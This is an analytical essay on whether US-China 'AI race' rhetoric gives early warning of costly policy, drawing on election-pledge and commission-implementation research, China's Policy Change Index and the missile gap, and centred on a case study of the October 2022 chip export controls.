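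One of the first uses of race rhetoric about AI failed to win government funding. In 2017 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. An official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI got its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019.

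Defence suppliers did better. Alexandr Wang, at Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and the software company Palantir also pressed for a larger military AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. This is consistent with the rhetoric having worked, but AI also improved enormously over those years, and the Pentagon might well have asked for more money even if neither company had mentioned China.

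Firms used the same justification against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them. The following year, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws again said the race required it, and Lawfare quotes a trade association, a lobbyist and advertisements making this argument. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

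That vote is hard to reconcile with Samm Sacks's remark that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Many senators accept that there is a race. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has warned that a country which falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Senators could believe this and still think states should be free to protect children or consumers. A shared justification makes a policy easier to argue for without removing the other objections to it.

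Lu's account shows that companies with different aims used the same rhetoric, and that some of them got what they wanted. We can't tell from it how often the rhetoric succeeded, because it doesn't list every time firms tried it. Officials and companies also seem to have encouraged each other, and there is some doubt about which side led. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy literature, finds that state actors and policy pundits largely drive the narrative because they see AI as important to national security, though it also reports that some critics think the narrative serves commercial interests. Lu describes how Mark Esper, the defence secretary, urged technology companies in 2019 to work with the military because of China's ambitions.

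A foreign government can follow much of this in the press. In May 2026 *Wired* reported that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund backed by technology investors, was behind a campaign that promoted AI and stoked fear of China. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published the next month, gave Chinese state media's account. But the campaign was already running when *Wired* exposed it. A rival government has more trouble interpreting campaigns that hide their funding, because it cannot tell whether ten warnings come from ten groups or from one.

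### From claims to spending and back

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe a loop in which people use claims about the race to authorise spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that the claims were right. They compared text from four sources in the months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025: American government documents, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

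Chips give the clearest example of the loop, in which each side could use the result of one policy to justify the next. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed with reduced performance so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. A US House committee took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls leaked and should be tightened. Xinhuanet concluded from the same chips that the controls had failed and that China should rely on its own innovation.

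Liu and Widder find a similar pattern in spending on computing power. Investors and officials already believed that better AI requires ever more of it, so they funded data centres, whose existence then seemed to confirm the belief. R1 appeared to need far less computing power than its American competitors, but American officials still concluded that the United States should build faster.

The comparison of what people said about DeepSeek is good evidence that governments can fit surprising news into a story they already tell, but weaker evidence that the story led to the funding. Private investors fund most American data centres, and they can lose confidence whatever officials say. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips.

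Ordinary users also paid less attention to the race than the officials did. Reddit discussion of the chips was largely about Nvidia's share price, while engineers on Zhihu praised DeepSeek and pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. Online enthusiasts don't represent voters, but if even they were focused on other things, race rhetoric may mostly win support from legislators, officials and investors. Opinion polls would then be a poor way to track its effects.

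### The people who took the argument into government

People's moves into government are easier to document than changes in opinion. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, chaired it. In its final report, in 2021, the commission recommended measures including more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 and studied many of the same questions.

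Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, served on the commission before he joined the White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went from CSET to technology posts there. According to a *Wired* report that Transformer cites, the three were among several people who did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls and whose time at CSET and in the White House science office overlapped.

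Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, helped this network grow by funding CSET and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that Matheny went on to lead. It also helped to fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Lu notes that the same foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder, which gives the publication little reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

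The same thing happened under Trump with different people. Michael Kratsios had been chief technology officer of the United States in Trump's first term, then worked for Scale AI, and returned to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. They and their colleagues talked about winning the race as much as Biden's officials had, but many wanted to sell American chips more widely. A foreign analyst could have learned more about chip policy from the new officials' previous jobs, and what they wrote while in them, than from how often they mentioned the race.

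These moves are a useful indicator because they are public and, in Biden's case, came well over a year before the controls. They are weaker evidence that the rhetoric mattered. A president may appoint people because he already agrees with them, in which case the appointment reflects his views without changing anyone's mind. A sceptic who ignores speeches could also reasonably watch appointments, since giving someone a post goes beyond talk.

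### Had officials already decided?

A sceptic would say that officials choose a policy first and find the rhetoric afterwards. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues more generally that American power makes ambitious foreign policies possible, and that leaders who want such policies exaggerate threats to win support. Organisations that benefit from the policies then exaggerate threats to protect themselves, and new leaders learn to do the same, either because it is politically safe or because they believe what they have heard.

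This account agrees with Christensen's more than it first appears to, because Truman had decided to help Greece before his speech but still needed Congress to pay for it. The two accounts disagree about whether the policy would have gone ahead without the rhetoric. A decision that still needs votes may give a rival weeks or months of warning, as the Truman Doctrine did. Years of warning are likely only if people outside government persuade officials to adopt a policy they did not already want.

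Some of the AI evidence supports the sceptic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who found that Biden's senior officials talked in public about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt" in private that every move was meant to keep China from winning. Anyone who judged them by their public statements would have underestimated how much they cared about the race. The account dates from January 2025, when those officials were about to leave office and may have wanted to look tough, so it is weak evidence of what they thought before the first big controls. Race rhetoric also continued under Trump while chip policy changed, which suggests that something else determined the policy.

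By contrast, the people at CSET and on the commission who later became officials had argued for limits on China's access to chip technology before they had the power to impose them. But Washington had already tightened some chip controls in 2020, so they were joining an effort that others had begun.

Dated private papers would be the best evidence of whether the rhetoric affected policy. If they show that officials had agreed on a control before the public campaign for it, and expected no trouble imposing it, the rhetoric was unnecessary. Legitimation did affect policy if officials abandoned a measure because they could not defend it in public, or accepted one they thought unwise because their own speeches had made it hard to refuse, as happened with aid to Chiang. Nobody has yet documented such a case for AI, though the records that would contain one are mostly still closed.

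If race rhetoric mainly builds support, officials should use more of it in the months before votes in Congress than before executive rules. A foreign analyst could check this without waiting for the archives to open. If officials use about as much before both, it is probably just how Washington talks about China. The analyst could also check whether legislators with no chip firms or data centres in their districts changed their position after a particular speech or report, since legislators with those interests might have voted the same way anyway.

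## How often does political talk come before costly policy outside AI?

To judge the record on AI, a forecaster needs to know how often political statements on other subjects lead to action. Most of the research measures a follow-through rate, the share of statements followed by action, whereas a hit rate is the share of policies preceded by such statements. The two rates can differ widely, as in the invented decade described earlier, where race rhetoric came before every control but usually no control followed the rhetoric.

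### Promises and recommendations

The best evidence concerns election pledges. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in twelve countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that took office kept a clear majority of their pledges, at least in part. In the United States, the president's party kept over 60 per cent. Single-party governments in countries such as Britain and Canada kept a higher share, and coalitions often kept a lower one.

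Most voters would find these rates surprisingly high. In a 2016 text of the study, Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey that asked people whether they agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. In 31 of 33 countries, more people disagreed than agreed. Researchers and voters may have different statements in mind. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if they could later check whether the promised action or outcome had happened, so they left out lines such as "we support fair treatment for all". A promise to stop selling a named class of chip to China would count. "America must win the AI race" would not, and nor would most race rhetoric, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't cover it.

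A checkable pledge is also less informative than the rate suggests, because a forecaster learns from it only how much more likely the policy has become. In the slightly smaller sample of the 2016 text, governing parties at least partly kept 59 per cent of their pledges. Some of these were promises to leave things as they were, and parties kept 89 per cent of those. Without them the rate falls to 56 per cent. Many pledges by parties that stayed out of government also came true, including 45 per cent in Germany, partly because opposition parties often promise what the government is promising or what any government would do.

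The American data cover presidential terms between 1977 and 2001. The headline rates count a promise that costs billions the same as one that costs nothing. Expensive promises are probably kept less often, since parties kept more of their pledges when the economy grew faster. Parties also make promises they have little hope of keeping. Republican platforms regularly called for a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. Thomson and colleagues note that such pledges can show commitment to important supporters. A candidate could promise a state AI megaproject for the same reason.

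Expert commissions make specific recommendations too, but usually lack the power to carry them out. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to find a strategy for defending the United States against cyber attacks, published 82 recommendations in March 2020. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) reports how many the government had carried out each year.

| Year of assessment | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation |
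|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% |

A recommendation counts as fully implemented once Congress has passed it, the president has issued an order or officials have taken some other definitive action. Congress created the post of national cyber director, for example, in its defence bill for 2021, less than a year after the commission proposed it. It probably helped that Senator Angus King, who co-chaired the commission, could argue for its proposals inside Congress. But Congress was unwilling to give each chamber a single committee on cybersecurity, as the commission also proposed, because existing committees would have lost power.

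The drop in 2025 shows how much the result depends on when someone counts. The Biden administration re-established a centre for intelligence on cyber threats, and Trump's director of national intelligence announced its closure in August 2025. A forecaster who predicted the centre in 2020 would have been right for about three years. Ma also has a category for recommendations that will not advance soon but are ready if a crisis comes, as NSC 68 was when North Korea invaded South Korea.

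The scoring was not independent, because the commission's successor project did it. Ma describes that project as both assessing the commission's work and advocating for it, and CPO Magazine links it to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. People in that position have reason to score generously, to show that the commission mattered, but also harshly, to put pressure on the government. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those in later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but the counts in the same report are 42 implemented and 37 nearly implemented, or 68 per cent.

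Former members of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 also graded the government's progress on 41 recommendations in December 2005, about a year and a half after their report. They gave one A-minus, twelve Bs, and seventeen Ds and Fs. If a B or better counts as success, the rate was 32 per cent, close to the Solarium figure for 2025.

A third is probably too high a starting estimate for the most costly AI proposals, because most of the Solarium recommendations would cost far less than a chip ban or the Manhattan-style AI effort that the House's Future of Defense Task Force urged in 2020.

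### Reading Chinese official statements

Foreign analysts have long searched the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, for signs of what the party will do next. In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) automated the search. Their Policy Change Index uses 1.9 million articles and covers 1951 to early 2019.

For each quarter, they trained a model on the previous five years of the newspaper to guess from an article's text, length and similar details whether it had appeared on the front page. They then tested the model on articles from the new quarter. If it did much better or worse on these than on articles from the previous five years that had been held back from training, the editors had probably changed their priorities.

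Only about 12 per cent of the articles were on the front page, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Chan and Zhong therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's front-page predictions that are right) and recall (the share of front-page articles that it correctly identifies).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

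The index is the gap between the F1 score for the five years and the score for the new quarter. For example, if the model scored 0.75 on the old articles and 0.60 on the new ones, the index would be 0.15.

The index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. It jumped again in the first quarter of 1993, and the government began a much broader programme of market reform that November. It also jumped in early 2004, well before the government launched its "Socialist Harmonious Society" policies in October 2005. But Chan and Zhong date this last policy change to 2005 in one passage and 2004 in another, and if 2004 is right, most of the lead time disappears.

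They also describe three failures. The index gave no advance warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, because Mao was secretly preparing to purge his opponents. It missed the 2008 stimulus package, which was a response to a sudden financial crisis. It never registered the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989 or the pause in reform that followed.

Chan and Zhong say the index has produced no major false alarms, but that is hard to check. They did not fix in advance how large a jump had to be or how soon a policy had to follow. They also compared most of the index with history they already knew, and their model used word meanings learned from the newspaper up to 2017. A forecast is a fairer test. Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, recalls that in 2019 the index suggested China would make no substantial concessions in its trade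 talks with the United States. The talks broke down two weeks later. The two countries signed a limited deal the following January, so even this success depends partly on what counts as a substantial concession.

The method works because one party controls the newspaper and uses it to prepare people for coming policy. It may help Washington forecast Chinese AI policy. Chan and Zhong write that similar indices built from American newspapers would not predict American policy, so Beijing could not use the method in the same way.

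Chinese official warnings to other countries follow a stricter code. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied the warnings Beijing has issued in crises since 1950 and ranked each by its source and wording. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesman's remark at a press briefing. In the *People's Daily*, an editorial outranks a commentator article. The wording escalates from telling an opponent not to play with fire, to warning that China's restraint has limits, to declaring that China has no choice but to counterattack.

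The crisis with Vietnam is an example of this system. In July 1978 Chinese border officials protested that Vietnam was pushing ethnic Chinese across the frontier. By October the foreign ministry was issuing strong protests. On 10 November *People's Daily* told Vietnam in an editorial not to ignore China's warnings, and in a second editorial on 25 December it told Vietnam not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. China attacked on 17 February 1979, 99 days after the first editorial and 54 days after the second.

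Godwin and Miller find the same pattern before China's three other major uses of force, in Korea in 1950, against India in 1962 and on the Soviet border in 1969. But Beijing also used the system in five crises in which, by their account, it stopped short of war. One was over the American war in Vietnam in the 1960s, and the others were over Taiwan in 1991, 1995–96, 1999 and 2003–04. Force therefore followed in four of the nine crises. The strength of the warnings was not a reliable guide to whether force would follow either, since those of 1999 were the sharpest since the Cold War but faded within days.

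Warnings of this kind are conditional, because China threatens force unless the other side changes course. The five crises without war are therefore not simply false alarms. In 1991, for instance, Taiwan's voters rejected the party that favoured independence. Godwin and Miller think the warnings may have worked. If they did, ignoring them because war rarely followed would have made war more likely. Most race rhetoric includes no such condition. An American senator who says the United States must beat China is not offering to drop chip controls in return for a Chinese concession, so if no controls follow, Beijing cannot conclude that its own good behaviour prevented them.

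### When threats alone change behaviour

A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) built an index from the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars, terrorism and tension between states. The main version uses ten newspapers from 1985 onwards, and a longer one uses three newspapers going back to 1900. When the index rises, investment and employment tend to fall afterwards, and investment falls most in the industries most exposed to the risk.

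The index also has two parts. *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century* (2026) explains that the threats index captures expectations of future adverse events, while the acts index captures events that have happened. In a 2019 draft covering the years since 1985, Caldara and Iacoviello found that threats did most of the economic harm. In the published version, they attribute the harm to both threats and acts. The evidence that threats matter is therefore fairly good, but the published version no longer claims that they matter more than acts.

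This supports part of the case for reacting to talk, since firms do seem to hold back before the worst has happened. It does not show that they are right to do so, or that the threats came true. The threats index is also a poor measure of talk alone, because it counts articles about military build-ups, which are costly actions. An equivalent index for AI would mix speeches about chip controls with reports that officials were already drafting them, and a Chinese chip buyer would learn much more from the reports.

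### Khrushchev's missile claims, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These costly signals proved that Soviet engineers could build a rocket able to reach the United States, but they did not show how many such missiles the country had. In early 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and that November he claimed that a single factory had made 250 in a year.

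American intelligence estimates in 1957 and 1958 already allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open up. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed and resisted the largest demands, but he still expanded the American missile programmes. In March 1961 Kennedy, by then president, asked Congress to speed up construction of submarines armed with Polaris missiles and to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles.

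The missile gap was in America's favour. In June 1961 the main intelligence estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after satellites had photographed far more of the Soviet Union, the estimate was 10 to 25. The true number was only a handful.

Washington could have checked Khrushchev's claims against several kinds of evidence before then. American radars and listening posts followed Soviet test flights, and analysts noticed a long lull in the tests that began in 1958, which was odd for a missile in mass production. The missile was also enormous and needed a railway, a huge concrete launch pad and many hours of preparation before firing, so a large force would have been hard to hide. U-2 spy planes photographed stretches of Soviet railway and found almost nothing. But they had covered only part of the country when the Soviet Union shot one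 down in May 1960 and Eisenhower ended the flights. Until the satellites had photographed more of the country, a cautious official could still believe that the missiles were in areas the planes had missed.

Khrushchev's motive was another reason for doubt. From November 1958 he was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and he had more leverage if they feared his missiles. This is the situation Fearon describes, in which a weak state gains by talking as if it were strong.

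Khrushchev's boasts explain only part of the American build-up. The Soviet Union really had launched Sputnik, and the air force and the missile makers wanted more missiles anyway. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, a month before the president asked for the increase. The United States also kept building after the September estimate and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev's words seem to have mattered largely because Americans who wanted a build-up could quote them.

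By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, partly because it was trying to catch up. Someone who set no time limit could therefore count Khrushchev's claims as a successful warning with a lead time of about ten years. But the claims were badly wrong for the officials who had to decide in 1961 what to build.

### Which speakers and statements predict best

Specific statements are more worth following than vague ones, if only because nobody can tell whether a vague one has come true. Specific statements by people in power come true most often. In the coalition governments that Thomson and colleagues studied, the odds that a party would fulfil a pledge were 85 per cent higher if it held the office of prime minister. Holding the ministry responsible for the subject made no significant difference. The United States does not have coalitions of this kind, but the result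 is a reason to give a president's commitment on chips more weight than a commerce secretary's.

Coalition parties were also more likely to fulfil a pledge when one of their partners had made a similar one. The nearest equivalent in Congress is support for the same measure from leading members of both parties, rather than shared rhetoric that America must win.

Godwin and Miller give similar advice about China. Phrases such as "playing with fire" often appear in minor commentary, so they tell analysts to pay more attention to the authority of the source than to the phrase. American rhetoric has no comparable official ranking of sources, so a foreign analyst would have to build one from the record by checking whose past statements about chips came before a rule and whose did not.

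But Khrushchev was as powerful as a speaker can be, and his claim of 250 missiles was specific. His claims misled people because they described something hidden and he gained if his rivals believed them. Talk is safer evidence when the speaker commits to future action before an audience that can punish them for dropping it, or when outsiders can soon check the claim. For instance, if a government announces a state AI megaproject, its rivals can look for the budget request, the chip orders and the construction site.

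Even an honest and powerful speaker will give little warning of a policy that works better as a surprise. The Cultural Revolution was one such policy, and some chip controls may be too.

These rates give a forecaster a starting point. Within a few years, a checkable promise by an American president's party has had a better than even chance of being at least partly fulfilled, and a commission's recommendation has had a roughly one-in-three chance of being fully implemented. Both figures should be lower for measures as expensive as a megaproject. None of this research gives a rate for slogans about winning a race, because researchers who count pledges exclude slogans.

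## Did rhetoric give warning of the October 2022 chip controls?

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first sweeping controls on China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. This case seems to offer the strongest support for the view that rhetoric gives early warning of policy. In March 2021 a government commission had described AI as a contest with China and recommended limits on chip-making equipment. Three weeks before the controls, a senior White House official said the old export policy was out of date. Whether either statement was a useful warning depends on when it was made and how closely it matched the controls.

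### The commission's report

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* said that China had the might, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It said the United States needed White House leadership and bipartisan support "to win the AI era".

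NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) also made specific recommendations. The commissioners expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because algorithms were already widely available, so they concentrated on hardware. Their main target was lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. They wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse China nearly all export licences for extreme ultraviolet equipment, which the most advanced chips require, and for immersion equipment, an older type whose better models could still make chips at 16 nanometres (nm) and below. Chipmakers use nanometre figures to label generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.

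The commission was much milder about AI chips themselves. It would have let American firms keep selling them to China if they certified that the buyers would not use them for human rights abuses and reported their sales every quarter. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly damage the American industry. In a draft order for the president, it wrote that such policies should slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

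*National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October* (Leishman, 2021) reports that, by the commission's own count, about 19 of its recommendations went into the defence act for fiscal 2021. Congress completed that act on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. Those recommendations came from the commission's earlier papers, so they are not evidence of how well the final report predicted policy.

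The final report's record on chips was mixed. The commission asked for public money and tax incentives for American chip factories, and the CHIPS Act provided both in August 2022. It also asked the Commerce Department for initial lists, by the end of 2021, of new technologies that needed controls. More than eight months after that deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still resisting lawmakers' demands for a master list. The Netherlands and Japan did not restrict immersion lithography machines until 2023. On AI chips, the government went much further than the commission had advised.

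### August to October 2022

The bureau's head, Alan Estevez, told Congress in July 2022 that he was reviewing export policy towards China. *Running Target*, a note on American technology controls by the China research firm Rhodium Group, listed most of what followed.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days before the full rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | President Biden signs the CHIPS Act | 59 |
| 12 August | The bureau restricts software for designing the most advanced chips | 56 |
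| 26 August | The government requires Nvidia to get a licence to sell its best AI chips to China | 42 |
| 31 August | Nvidia discloses the requirement | 37 |
| 11 September | Reuters reports that broader rules are coming | 26 |
| 16 September | Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gives his speech | 21 |
| 7 October | The bureau issues the rules | 0 |

The bureau restricted Nvidia through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports because a military might use them. Such letters were rare, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). This one covered two chips, the A100 and the forthcoming H100. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in speed and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips, as Converge Digest reported in *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia*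 (2022). Nvidia told investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales, a figure McGregor (2022) cited in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

The letter was legally binding and cost an American company revenue, so it was itself a costly policy. The American government had therefore begun to act by 26 August, five days before the public knew.

Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department planned to put two restrictions into formal rules. One would cover AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. The other would stop three American equipment makers from supplying Chinese factories that make computing (logic) chips more advanced than 14 nm.

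Sullivan spoke five days later at a summit held in Washington by the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt and the NSCAI's former executive director ran this organisation. The contributors' page of its *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022) confirms Schmidt's role. A foreign analyst who treated the summit's hosts and the NSCAI as independent sources would have counted the same people twice.

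Most of the speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), was about research funding, skilled immigration and alliances. In a few sentences on export controls, Sullivan said the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Now, for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He cited that year's controls on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary. He did not mention China in that passage and gave no date or technical threshold for new rules.

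### What changed on 7 October

A sliding scale lets a rival advance while staying a fixed distance behind. Suppose American chipmakers are on generation 10 and China is allowed to buy equipment for generation 8. When the Americans reach generation 12, China is allowed to buy equipment for generation 10, so the gap is still two generations. If Washington instead fixes the limit at generation 8, the gap grows to four, unless China learns to make the later equipment itself.

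The October rules fixed the limit. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the main measures. Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to send equipment to Chinese factories that made any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, if they used the newer three-dimensional transistors
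- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nm or below
- NAND flash, used for long-term storage, with 128 or more layers

The bureau would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones, such as those South Korean firms run in China. The rules also restricted the parts China would need to build its own chip-making machines, and some chips that foreign companies made with American technology. American companies and individuals ("US persons") now needed a licence to help advanced Chinese factories.

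Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the United States was cutting China off from both the best AI chips and what it would need to design and make replacements. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, had only begun mass production at 14 nm in 2022, eight years after Intel, and the rules cut off even the older equipment for that production. Allen concluded that the United States was trying to push China's capability below its existing level, a goal that went well beyond staying two generations ahead.

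This differed greatly from the commission's advice. Its executive summary had called for staying at least two generations ahead, which allowed for a bigger lead. But the commission had wanted allies to act together and AI chip sales to continue with some paperwork. The administration consulted its allies but acted alone, and told sellers to expect refusals for the best AI chips.

### Nineteen months or three weeks

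The commission's report came nineteen months before the full rules and almost eighteen months before Nvidia's letter, which was long enough for a Chinese factory to order machines and store spare parts. The advice was also easy to find, since Reuters covered it immediately in a story that The Financial Express ran as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The commission had already recommended controls on chip-making equipment in an interim report of November 2019. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer, suggested in *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that it might show what the Commerce Department would control next.

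The report would have prepared its readers well for some of the rules and badly for others. A Chinese chip manufacturer would have known that its equipment supply was at risk. A Chinese cloud company would have expected to fill in forms for its Nvidia chips, but in August 2022 it would have found that it could not buy them.

Race rhetoric contributed little even to the useful part of this warning. The factory could act because the commission had named types of machine and the countries that made them, not because it had talked about winning the AI era. Washington had also already acted against chip equipment sales. In 2019 it pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, and by March 2021 American equipment makers were subject to some export controls. An analyst who had followed only those actions would have expected more limits on equipment.

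Whether the report counts as a correct warning also depends on the time limit. A forecaster who allowed one year for new chip controls on China to follow the report would have recorded a false alarm in March 2022, but a two-year limit would have made it a hit.

Sullivan's speech gave much less warning, and none for AI chips. He spoke three weeks before the equipment controls but three weeks after Nvidia received its letter. By then, the restriction he was explaining already applied to companies that wanted to buy A100s.

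Estevez's July testimony is a better candidate for an early warning from someone with authority. It came ten to fourteen weeks before the rules and nearly four weeks or more before Nvidia's letter. He ran the agency that would issue both, and the evidence from outside AI suggests tracking statements by people with that kind of power over the outcome. But he had announced a review, which might have led to modest changes, and announcing a review is not the same as arguing that America must win.

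Neither Estevez nor Sullivan needed to win votes for the rules, because the bureau already had the legal power to make them. Their statements were useful mainly as evidence of work officials had begun. If rhetoric helped cause these controls, the commission's report is a more plausible example, since it came early enough to influence people, including a commissioner who later joined the White House.

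Rhodium Group thought the midterm elections of 8 November were also affecting the timing. It expected the White House to announce a series of tough measures that autumn, before the vote, so that Republicans could not take the lead on China. The rules came out a month before the elections. If Rhodium was right, the election date, which was known years in advance, helped to forecast when the rules would appear.

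### What Rhodium Group got right

*Running Target* is valuable because its analysts stated their view before the outcome was known. They quoted Sullivan's speech of 16 September 2022 and treated the new rules as still to come, so they must have finished the note before the rules were issued on 7 October. The note therefore preceded the rules by at most three weeks.

| What Rhodium Group expected | Main basis | What happened |
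|---|---|---|
| Controls on equipment for logic chips at 14 nm | The Reuters report, with Sullivan's speech as support | The rules used 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Possible limits on what US persons could do for China | Powers already in American export law | The rules included them |
| More controls on whole technologies and fewer on named firms | Nvidia's disclosure and Sullivan's speech | Mostly right, though the rules also tightened controls on 28 listed Chinese organisations |
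| Controls that reached foreign companies | Slow progress in talks with allies | The rules included them |
| Screening of American investment in China, beginning with a duty to notify the Treasury | Press reports about a planned order | Biden signed an order in August 2023 that banned some investments as well |
| No forecast about memory chips | | The rules covered both DRAM and NAND |

This is a good result for a short note, though the 14 nm forecast is less impressive than it looks because Reuters had already published the number. Rhodium interpreted the number as a lasting limit, and the speech helped with that. If Washington no longer wanted to stay only two generations ahead, it had no reason to loosen the limit as technology improved.

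Rhodium expected the United States to freeze China's chipmaking at its existing level, 14 nm. If Allen is right about SMIC, the rules were harsher, and SMIC might have wrongly concluded from the forecast that its existing production was safe.

The forecast of limits on US persons is harder to score because Rhodium mentioned them only as one of the powers it was watching and gave no probability. If every such mention counts as a prediction, the ones that didn't come true should count too, and a careful analyst will always mention several. Still, the limits were among the least obvious parts of the rules, and neither the speech nor Rhodium's summary of the Reuters report mentioned them. Rhodium identified them by asking which legal powers the bureau had not yet fully used.

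The investment order is another case where whether the warning counts as correct depends on the time limit. Rhodium cited a report by the news site Semafor that the White House planned to issue the order before the midterms, and Sullivan mentioned progress on it in his speech. The order came eleven months after the speech, so the warning was sound for an investor with a long horizon but a false alarm for one who had rearranged a fund by November.

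### What the speech added to the leaks

By 11 September, the business press had reported that the United States had stopped Nvidia's best chips from reaching China and planned to restrict chipmaking equipment at about 14 nm. That threshold would have been hard to infer from official documents alone. The August software rule concerned chips at about 5 nm and below, and the CHIPS Act still let subsidised companies make older chips, at 28 nm and above, in China. An analyst with only these two costly policies could have guessed any threshold between 5 and 28 nm. The 14 nm figure came from a leak, which was neither race rhetoric nor costly policy.

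Nvidia's letter also pointed to further controls. Many critics complained that stopping Nvidia's sales would hand its customers to Chinese chip designers. Allen agrees that the letters made little sense on their own and writes that industry experts were waiting for a second step. The obvious second step was to stop those designers from getting their chips made. This costly action was informative partly because it was incomplete, which observers could see without any speech.

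Allen also writes that stock market investors considered only the chip ban for a full month, but Reuters had reported the equipment plan well before that month was over. Either investors did not trust the report, in which case a senior official's speech might have been useful as confirmation, or Allen is exaggerating how little they knew.

Sullivan's speech confirmed the direction of policy, but even a trade specialist could not tell from it how severe the rules would be. William Reinsch of CSIS wrote in *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column published shortly after the speech, that it was the most explicit statement so far of the administration's change of policy. It did not much surprise him, because he had predicted the change several weeks earlier. He also wrote that the Commerce Department had so far moved cautiously, and he hoped it would continue to do so. Within three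 weeks, the department had issued the broadest chip controls yet.

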